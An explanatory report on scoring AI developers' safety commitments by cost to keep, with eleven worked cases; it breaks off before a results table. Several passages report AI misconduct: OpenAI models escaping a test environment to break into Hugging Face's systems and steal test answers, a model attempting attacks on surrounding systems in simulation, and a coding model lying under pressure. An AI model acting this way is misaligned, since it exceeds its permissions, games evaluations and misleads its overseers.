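# Cost-weighted adherence scores for AI developers' safety commitments

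## What an adherence score measures and where cost enters

An adherence score measures how well an organisation has kept its public promises. To score a developer of advanced AI systems, the scorer lists the developer's safety commitments, checks which ones the developer kept when they came due, and reports the result as a percentage. A cost-weighted adherence score gives more weight to the commitments that were expensive to keep.

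A hypothetical case shows why the weights are useful. Suppose a developer makes ten promises. Nine are to publish documents, such as a risk policy, a report on each new model and a summary of outside testing. The tenth is not to release a model that crosses a danger threshold set by the developer itself. The developer publishes all nine documents on time, then releases a model that crosses the threshold. A plain count gives it 90%, which makes it look reliable. Gallagher describes a similar case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit. The developer xAI released a model that failed a limit in its own published policy.

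### Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and SB 53

Many of these promises sit in safety frameworks, which are company policies on how a developer will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A key part of these frameworks is a set of promises to respond in a stated way, for instance with stronger safeguards, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these if-then commitments. Other promises came out of dealings with governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, on matters such as adversarial testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Apple signed in 2024.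 *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed part of this when it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Before amendments, the maximum was $10 million,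 according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The duty is narrow because developers still decide much of what their frameworks promise, and they can change the promises if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty also applies only to the document that a developer publishes to satisfy the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for that purpose and left its older, more detailed policy voluntary. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A million-dollar penalty is also small compared with OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion, so it probably does not change which commitments are expensive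 to keep.

### Commitments, tests and outcomes

A **commitment** is a public statement by a developer that it will do, or refrain from doing, something specific for safety. The nearest worked-out definition comes from research on the G7 governments, whose summit promises researchers at the University of Toronto have graded every year since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, uses a broader definition that includes statements of any strength from "must" down to "may". That definition suits a study of changing texts better than it suits a score, because a developer cannot break a promise that it "may consider" doing something. Stelling and colleagues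 found that most frameworks use such phrases for important steps such as pausing development. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies commitments* similarly distinguishes a developer's explanation of its plans from a binding commitment. The record should exclude plans that the developer never promised to follow.

A **test** is an occasion on which a commitment applied and the developer had to keep or break it. For a promise to publish a report with every model, each release is a test. Tests of if-then commitments are harder to identify, because they occur only when a model reaches the threshold, and the developer usually measures whether one has. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable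 calls under that pressure, but an outsider who sees no declared test cannot be sure that none occurred.

Each commitment then gets one of five **outcomes**. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | A test occurred and the developer did what it had promised | It promised a safety report with each release, and the report came out on release day |
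| Broken | A test occurred and the developer did not do what it had promised | It promised outside testers four weeks with each model and gave them five days |
| Disputed | A test occurred, and the developer and its critics disagree about whether it kept the promise | It promised an independent review and hired a firm that it partly owns |
| Withdrawn | The developer removed or weakened the promise before any test | It promised to pause at a certain capability level, then deleted the sentence while its best model was well short of that level |
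| Untested | The promise is still in force, but the situation has not arisen or the developer has not declared it | It promised to announce any theft of its model weights within two days, and it knows of no theft |

"Disputed" needs its own category because often nobody has the authority to settle whether a developer kept a commitment, and a scorer who codes such a case as kept or broken takes a side. For example, the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to publish risk ratings its own framework called for, and OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported with Beatrice Nolan for Fortune).

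Timing matters for "withdrawn" because a developer that deletes a promise after failing to keep it has still broken it. Withdrawal and weakening are common enough to affect any score. Zhu traced 710 commitment instances through twelve framework revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Those figures cover only changes to the text, so they don't separate promises that developers dropped before any test from promises they dropped after one.

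An adherence score can count a commitment as kept even if it was never tested. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, many companies "vacuously" earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because they had no audio or image models.

### What "cost" means

The **cost** of a commitment is what the developer gives up by keeping it at the time of the test, compared with what it would have done anyway. A long technical report may take a team weeks to write, but if the company would have published it regardless, to attract customers, the promise to publish had almost no cost. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they scored reported their models' capabilities, and they note that market forces clearly reward this. They also recommend that companies disclose whether a commitment changed their behaviour from what it might otherwise have been. Scorers need this information to estimate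 cost, but they seldom have it.

The timing of the test matters because the cost of keeping a commitment changes. A promise not to release a model above some threshold costs a developer nothing while every model it can build is far below that threshold. Two years later, keeping the same promise might require holding back a finished product while competitors sell theirs.

Cost is also different from importance. Restricting which employees can copy a model's weights might prevent a disaster and cost very little, while a six-month delay might be very expensive and, in some cases, make nobody safer. Weighting by cost measures what the developer gave up, so a scorer who wants to know how much harm the promise averted needs other weights.

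### The formula

The score is the weighted share of tested commitments that the developer kept:

score = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of tested commitments, k is 1 for a commitment the developer kept and 0 for one it broke, and w is the weight. The sum excludes withdrawn and untested commitments. A disputed commitment has no settled k, so the simplest treatment is to compute the score twice, once with k = 1 and once with k = 0, and report both.

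A developer with two tested commitments might keep its promise to publish a safety report but break its promise to hold back any model above its danger threshold.

- With equal weights, the score is (1×1 + 1×0) / (1 + 1) = 50%.
- With weights of 9 to 1 in favour of the threshold promise, it is (1×1 + 9×0) / (1 + 9) = 10%.

A second developer that skipped the report but held back the model would also score 50% with equal weights, but 90% with the 9-to-1 weights.

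Only the ratios between weights affect the score, so weights of 9 and 1 give the same score as 900 and 100. A commitment's **cost weight** is therefore best read as its share of the total, here 90% for the threshold promise and 10% for the report. The scorer can get these shares from a ranking of the commitments from cheapest to costliest, or from dollar estimates. The score changes if one dollar estimate is wrong relative to another, but not if every estimate is twice too high.

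Easy promises still add up under weighting. In the ten-promise case from the beginning, if the threshold promise has a weight of 9 and each of the nine documents has a weight of 1, a developer that delivers the documents but breaks the threshold promise scores 9/18, or 50%. The threshold promise would need a weight of 81 to lower that score to 10%. A developer can therefore raise its score by making and keeping many easy promises, and a scorer can raise it accidentally by splitting one easy promise into several. The Global Governance Program has rules for when to split a pledge. It counts a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and through alternative energy sources as two commitments because the pledge names two separate instruments. Any score for AI developers needs a similar rule, fixed before the scorer knows the outcomes.

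### Three uses of the number

People might want an adherence score for different reasons, and the right weights depend on the reason.

One use of an adherence score is to summarise past conduct. A journalist may want to know what share of its promises a company kept last year, and equal weights work well for that. An official considering penalties would care more about how serious each breach was. SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation and doesn't mention what compliance would have cost.

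An adherence score can also be used as evidence of how strongly a developer is inclined to keep its word. The Global Governance Program gives a similar reason for grading governments: the grades help show how much credibility leaders bring to summits. For this purpose, a commitment deserves weight to the extent that a developer that took its promises seriously would have acted differently from one that did not. Both would publish a report that helps sales, but they are more likely to act differently when a promise becomes expensive to keep. This is the strongest reason to include cost in the formula. The reason is clearer for promises kept than for promises broken, but the formula gives a commitment the same weight either way.

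The last use is to forecast what the developer will do when much is at stake, for example whether it would delay its best model if a safety evaluation went badly. The most relevant past tests are those that resembled the coming one in cost and in other ways, such as who made the decision and how close the competition was. A developer may have faced one or two such tests, or none. If the coming test would cost a hundred times more than any it has faced, the forecast is an extrapolation however the past tests are weighted.

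Whatever the purpose, a high score does not mean that a developer's models are safe, because a company that promises little and keeps its promises scores 100%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

### Whether such a score exists

As of early December 2026, no published score for AI developers appears to weight commitments by what they cost to keep. Wang and colleagues weight 30 yes-or-no indicators equally. Stelling and colleagues assign weights to 65 criteria, but they grade what developers' frameworks say and don't assess conduct. The Future of Life Institute's index relies on the judgement of seven outside reviewers, who assigned grades across 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

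The closest precedent is research on the G7, which has tried to account for how ambitious a promise is, as a rough measure of its difficulty. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, scored ambition out of five, using criteria that included whether a promise changed the status quo. Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, compared 108 commitments over six years and found a correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The summit with the highest compliance, at 88%, had the least ambitious promises. If that pattern held for AI developers, a high unweighted score might mostly reflect easy promises.

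Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, found the reverse. Kirton classed a promise as ambitious if its verb committed governments to do more than before. Among 20 priority commitments from the 2025 summit, compliance averaged 78% for the 12 ambitious ones and 35% for the other eight. Kirton reports that adjusting for ambition lowers the overall score from 75% to 61%, but these figures are inconsistent. With equal weights, the 20 commitments average 60.8%, which already matches the adjusted score. Extra weight on the ambitious ones would raise the average towards 78%, so the drop from 75% does not appear to come from weighting for difficulty.

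Burton and Kirton measured ambition differently, which may be why they disagree. Burton's scale depends on whether a promise names an action within a government's control or a result beyond it. Kirton's verb test can understate cost because it rates any promise to "continue" something as unambitious. A developer's promise to continue withholding its most dangerous models would get this low rating, even if keeping the promise later meant giving up the company's most valuable product.

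## Eleven commitments by four developers, with their outcomes and costs

The example record contains eleven real commitments: four by OpenAI (O1 to O4), three by Anthropic (A1 to A3), two by Google (G1 and G2) and two by xAI (X1 and X2). All later calculations use these eleven.

These eleven commitments illustrate a method and are not a basis for ranking the companies. Most of the cases became public because somebody complained, and watchdogs rarely publicize a safety report that comes out on time, so a complete record would contain many more routine promises that developers kept. The sample is also very small. Google has one tested commitment, so its score can only be 0% or 100%.

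| | Commitment | Test or change | Outcome | Cost band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O1 | Hold back a model rated Critical until its safeguards are good enough | Astra, August to September 2026 | Kept, by OpenAI's account | High |
| O2 | Apply safeguards against misalignment to models with High cyber capability | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed | Middle |
| O3 | Assess new models by risk tier and publish the details | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Disputed | Low |
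| O4 | Hold back models above a set level of risk, whatever rivals do | Weakened in April 2025 | Withdrawn | Highest |
| A1 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Dropped in February 2026 | Withdrawn | Highest |
| A2 | Keep limits on surveillance and weapons uses, even for the Pentagon | Demand for unrestricted use, early 2026 | Kept | High |
| A3 | Define safety level ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Disputed | Low |
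| G1 | Run new evaluations when a model's performance rises materially | Deep Think update, February 2026 | Disputed | Low |
| G2 | Pause if a model approaches a danger threshold | Weakened by mid-2026 | Withdrawn | Highest |
| X1 | Publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025 | Fuller version in August 2025 | Broken | Low |
| X2 | Deploy no model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Disputed | Middle |

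Some of these commitments came due more than once. Each outcome refers only to the occasion in the table.

### The cost bands

| Band | Assumed cost | What keeping the promise takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $1 million | Writing a document, or running tests that already exist |
| Middle | $30 million | Building new safeguards, or delaying a product that is not the flagship |
| High | $1 billion | Holding back the best model for weeks, or losing a major customer |
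| Highest | At least $1 billion | Holding back for as long as necessary while rivals go ahead |

The dollar amounts are assumptions. Each is roughly 30 times the previous one, and since only their ratios affect a score, the first three bands are equivalent to weights of 1, 30 and 1,000.

Gallagher reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026, which is about $385 million a week. A company can keep selling its existing models while a new one is delayed, so a week of delay should cost much less than a week of revenue. If it cost a tenth, a company of that size would lose about $38 million per week of delay, or about $1 billion over six months. The tenth is a guess, which is one reason to check later how much the scores change when the costs do.

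The highest band covers promises to stop development unilaterally. It has no figure of its own because no developer has had to keep one, and developers' recent statements suggest that they think keeping one would be very expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all endorsed pausing frontier development in some form, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

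### OpenAI

**O1: holding back a Critical model.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it has written the standards down. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a fair reading is that the safeguards have to exist and work.

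The test came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased Astra and was slowing the model down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

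On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. In the same announcement it judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for that judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test with cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

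This commitment counts as kept, but the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own account. The company delayed "parts of" Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which is less than a full halt. It can reply that the model was not officially Critical until 1 September, when the safeguards were already ready. That reply is somewhat weak, because OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that practice, the test of this commitment began on 7 August.

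Astra may not have been the first Critical model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two other models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several experts told Fortune that those models appeared to meet the Critical definition (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, 2026). The Midas Project's founder agreed that they met it on a plain reading, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating. If those models were Critical, OpenAI's commitment was tested in July in a case that O1 does not cover.

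The framework was also unfinished at this level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it rated Astra under the existing version.

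The cost band is high because OpenAI delayed its best model while competitors kept selling theirs. The company wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. The commitment did not cause all of that cost, since OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident and would presumably have paused some training anyway. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that later in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, again over safety concerns. That decision is not part of O1.

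**O2: safeguards against misalignment.** A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring did not check actions as they happened and was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks would call for.

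OpenAI argues that the promise did not apply. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. The framework gives this reading some support, but not much. The phrase appears in the cybersecurity row of the framework's table, in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Gallagher names two more outside analysts who reached the same conclusion.

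Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for that, so it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. Its safety report contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI also wrote that results from its simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. The argument resumed in July, when the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly operated on their own for days.

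O2 counts as disputed. Keeping the promise on the critics' reading would have required stronger internal monitoring or a delay to the internal use of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it introduced in August has an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run the models) that it monitors. No published estimate covers GPT-5.3-Codex, so placing O2 in the middle band is a judgement.

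**O3: risk tiers.** In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. The framework sets tiers numbered one to three for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without numbered tiers, and OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory.

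Forlini reports that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention the tiers. The Midas Project's allegation under SB 53 is based on that omission. OpenAI maintains that it complies and says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The wording is weaker than alleged. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It didn't explicitly promise to publish a tier number. The omission hardly matters for cyber offence, because the definition of tier three is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and OpenAI did publish that rating for Astra. But The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the published ratings contain no substitute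 for that missing tier.

O3 is therefore disputed rather than broken. Its cost band is low because OpenAI already writes a long safety document for each major model and could add a few ratings to it. An alarming loss-of-control rating might hurt the company more through bad publicity, but the band doesn't include that harm.

**O4: holding back whatever rivals do.** Before April 2025, OpenAI had said that it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" from its 2025 framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Under a new section on competitors, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

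To use that exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The pledge still constrains OpenAI somewhat, but it now depends on what rivals do.

O4 counts as withdrawn because the change came before any clear test. OpenAI wrote in the same document that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The cost would have been in the highest band, because the original pledge had no time limit and a competitor could have taken OpenAI's customers in the meantime. Fortune reports that experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, but several praised its clearer risk categories.

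### Anthropic

**A1: pausing if safeguards lag.** In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. A later version added an exception if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the core commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026.

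According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change by telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

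A1 counts as withdrawn because Anthropic dropped it without having declared a case in which its safeguards fell short. Such a case may have occurred undeclared before the withdrawal, which is part of why withdrawn pledges are hard to score. A1 is in the highest cost band. Gallagher describes the slowdown that the old policy could have required as "commercially devastating".

**A2: refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use.** Anthropic sells its models to the US military but limits their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic refused and forfeited the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

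This is the clearest costly promise in the record, because Anthropic lost business by refusing a customer's request to give up its limits. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". After a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, a reporter pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. It is hard to see how he could be sure of that without knowing how the system was used.

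A2 counts as kept because the criticism concerns other military work, and nobody disputes that Anthropic refused this demand. A scorer who treated the strike as another test of the same limits would probably have to code that test as disputed. The high band is also an assumption, which allows for other business Anthropic might lose along with the contract. A scorer who counted only the contract would probably use a smaller figure.

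**A3: defining ASL-4 in advance.** Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. In 2023 it wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would settle the next set of rules before needing them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not met this commitment.

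Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels work. It later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which would show a model getting close to the next level, and that these were still missing. A commenter on the article suggested that Anthropic might not yet have "reached" ASL-3, because it had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed them.

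A scorer could count A3 as kept, broken, withdrawn or untested, depending on which of these arguments they accept. This report counts it as disputed because Anthropic says it did much of what it promised and its critic disagrees. The case for "withdrawn" is also good, because the October 2024 revision came before the release. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but the main version history did not explicitly mention it. The cost is low because defining a level and its warning signs takes research and writing time, and the company could have done that work well before the model was ready.

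### Google

**G1: new evaluations for Deep Think.** Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This was very likely a material increase.

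Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

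The commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, is to carry out evaluations, and Google says it carried some out. If they covered the dangers in its framework, Google may have kept its promise and only published late. An outsider cannot tell without seeing the evaluations, so G1 is disputed. The cost is low because Google already had tests to run on one more system. Keeping the promise might have delayed the update by about a week at most, which could cost more than $1 million if many customers were waiting for it.

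**G2: the pause pledge.** The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among four companies that have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. It says some of these companies cited conditions that depend on competitors, and it asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". This is the least detailed entry in the record because the institute's summary covers all four companies in one sentence and gives no date for Google's change. Coding G2 as withdrawn therefore assumes that the pledge was not tested before the change. G2 is in the highest cost band for the same reason as O4 and A1.

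### xAI

**X1 (Seoul deadline).** At the 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and fifteen other companies promised that by 10 February 2025 they would have policies in place for evaluating the risks of their most advanced models. xAI published a draft that month, but according to Gallagher it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a more complete version in August, about six months late.

X1 counts as broken because the draft is full of placeholders and doesn't tell anyone how xAI will evaluate its models, which was the purpose of the promise. A more generous scorer might accept the draft as a framework. xAI was not unusual in falling short. According to a Midas Project press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), a majority of the companies, including Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to meet every component of the pledge. The cost of keeping the promise was low, since several competitors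 had already published frameworks that xAI could have followed.

**X2: the limit on dishonesty.** By Gallagher's account, xAI's August 2025 framework said the company could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. The objection is reasonable, and so is a simpler one: a company that wanted to exempt coding models could have written the exemption into a policy that was a week old. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a figure of 49%, just inside the limit.

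X2 counts as disputed because xAI contests whether the rule applied. It is probably the closest of the five disputed entries to a plain breach. X2 is in the middle cost band on the assumption that xAI would have had to retrain the model or hold it back for several weeks. Grok Code Fast 1 was a specialised product, so delaying it would have cost less than delaying the company's best general model.

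### How the calculations treat disputed entries

Eight of the eleven commitments were tested, and five of those eight outcomes are disputed. Each calculation is therefore done twice, first with all five coded as broken (the critics' view) and then with all five coded as kept (the developers' view). Only O1 and A2 count as kept in the first version, and only X1 counts as broken in the second.

For any set of weights, the two runs give the lowest and highest scores that the disputes allow, because changing an entry from broken to kept can only raise a score. A scorer who settled the disputes one at a time would get a score between those two, and might reasonably accept Google's account of G1 but reject xAI's account of X2.

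A3 is the exception, because a scorer could settle that dispute by coding A3 as withdrawn. This would remove A3 from the calculation, and Anthropic's score would then depend entirely on A2.

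## Scores that leave cost out

People who score AI developers mostly ignore what a commitment costs to keep. Some count every item equally, others give more weight to the practices they consider most important for safety, and a few doubt that a single number is useful. All these approaches take less work than estimating costs, so a cost-weighted score has to add something to justify the extra work.

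### Equal weights

The main example of equal weighting is Wang and colleagues' study of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House. Those commitments were too vague to grade directly. One of them, for instance, covers trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection in a single sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text, and wrote criteria for each. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

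The researchers checked documents that each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They scored an indicator 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people scoring by coin flip would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial.

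A company's score is the number of indicators it met, divided by 30. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

The percentages measure how much adherence each company documented, so a zero on an indicator doesn't mean that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights but published nothing about it got the same zero as a company that left them unprotected.

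#### Easy points

Equal weighting gives an easy indicator as much influence as a hard one, and the data contain several easy ones. All 16 companies got the point for reporting capabilities. They also all got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The four watermarking indicators are a bigger problem. Only eight of the companies had models that produce audio or images, yet 14 got all four points. A company with no such models could get those four points, do nothing else, and score 4/30, or 13.3%. Apple got the same score, but it had audio and image models, missed all four watermarking points, and got its four points for other things.

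Model-weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 22.9%. (The 17% in the paper's abstract uses a score of zero for Palantir, which has full marks in the full table.) The low average is weak evidence that companies kept the cheap promises and broke the expensive ones, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Secrecy is a worse explanation for the second-lowest average, 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them.

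High scores may also reflect what companies were doing anyway. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better, which would explain part of the 24-point gap.

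#### What counts as one item

When all indicators count equally, a commitment's weight also depends on how many indicators the scorer splits it into. Wang and colleagues split the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on rewards for reporting flaws into two. Public reporting therefore makes up 23% of the total score and the rewards make up 7%, although nobody decided that public reporting was more than three times as important.

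The paper also contains the figures for counting each of the eight commitments equally, instead of each indicator. This lowers the average from 53% to 49% and puts Microsoft ahead of Google, 74% to 72%. Google leads by 77% to 73% when indicators count equally, because it met one more indicator than Microsoft on three of the commitments and one fewer on two. Microsoft leads when commitments count equally mainly because the commitment on rewards for reporting flaws has only two indicators, so Microsoft's extra point there is worth half of that commitment. Weighting indicators equally and weighting commitments equally are both "equal" weightings, and neither is obviously the right one.

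#### The case for equal weights

The best defence of the method is that anyone can check it. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores, each with a justification and references to its sources. A reader who thinks the watermarking points are undeserved can delete them and recalculate in a few minutes. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators lose information and note that others could use the data to build different scores. These could include scores weighted by cost.

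Equal weights also have a statistical argument in their favor. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, discusses formulas that combine several measurements into one prediction, such as a student's grades. A "proper" formula uses the weights that best predict the outcome, while an "improper" one sets them some other way, such as by making them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper formulas predict better than expert intuition, and called equal weights "quite robust".

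One of these formulas predicted whether a marriage was happy by comparing how often a couple had sex with how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and the reverse was true for 28 of the 30 happy couples (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*).

Equal weights do well partly because they don't have to be estimated. Weights fitted to a small dataset pick up chance patterns in it and can rank a minor factor above a major one. The choice of weights also matters less when the measurements tend to rise and fall together, because most sensible weights then produce similar predictions.

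The argument applies only partly to AI developers. Students' eventual grades show which formula predicted best. Nobody has a comparable record of which developers kept their word when it mattered, so a scorer cannot fit weights to past outcomes and has to choose between equal weights and somebody's judgement. That counts somewhat in favour of equal weights. But an indicator that every company meets cannot help predict anything, and if the developers that keep easy promises often fail to keep hard ones, the choice of weights can reverse a ranking.

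With equal weights, the example record gives these scores:

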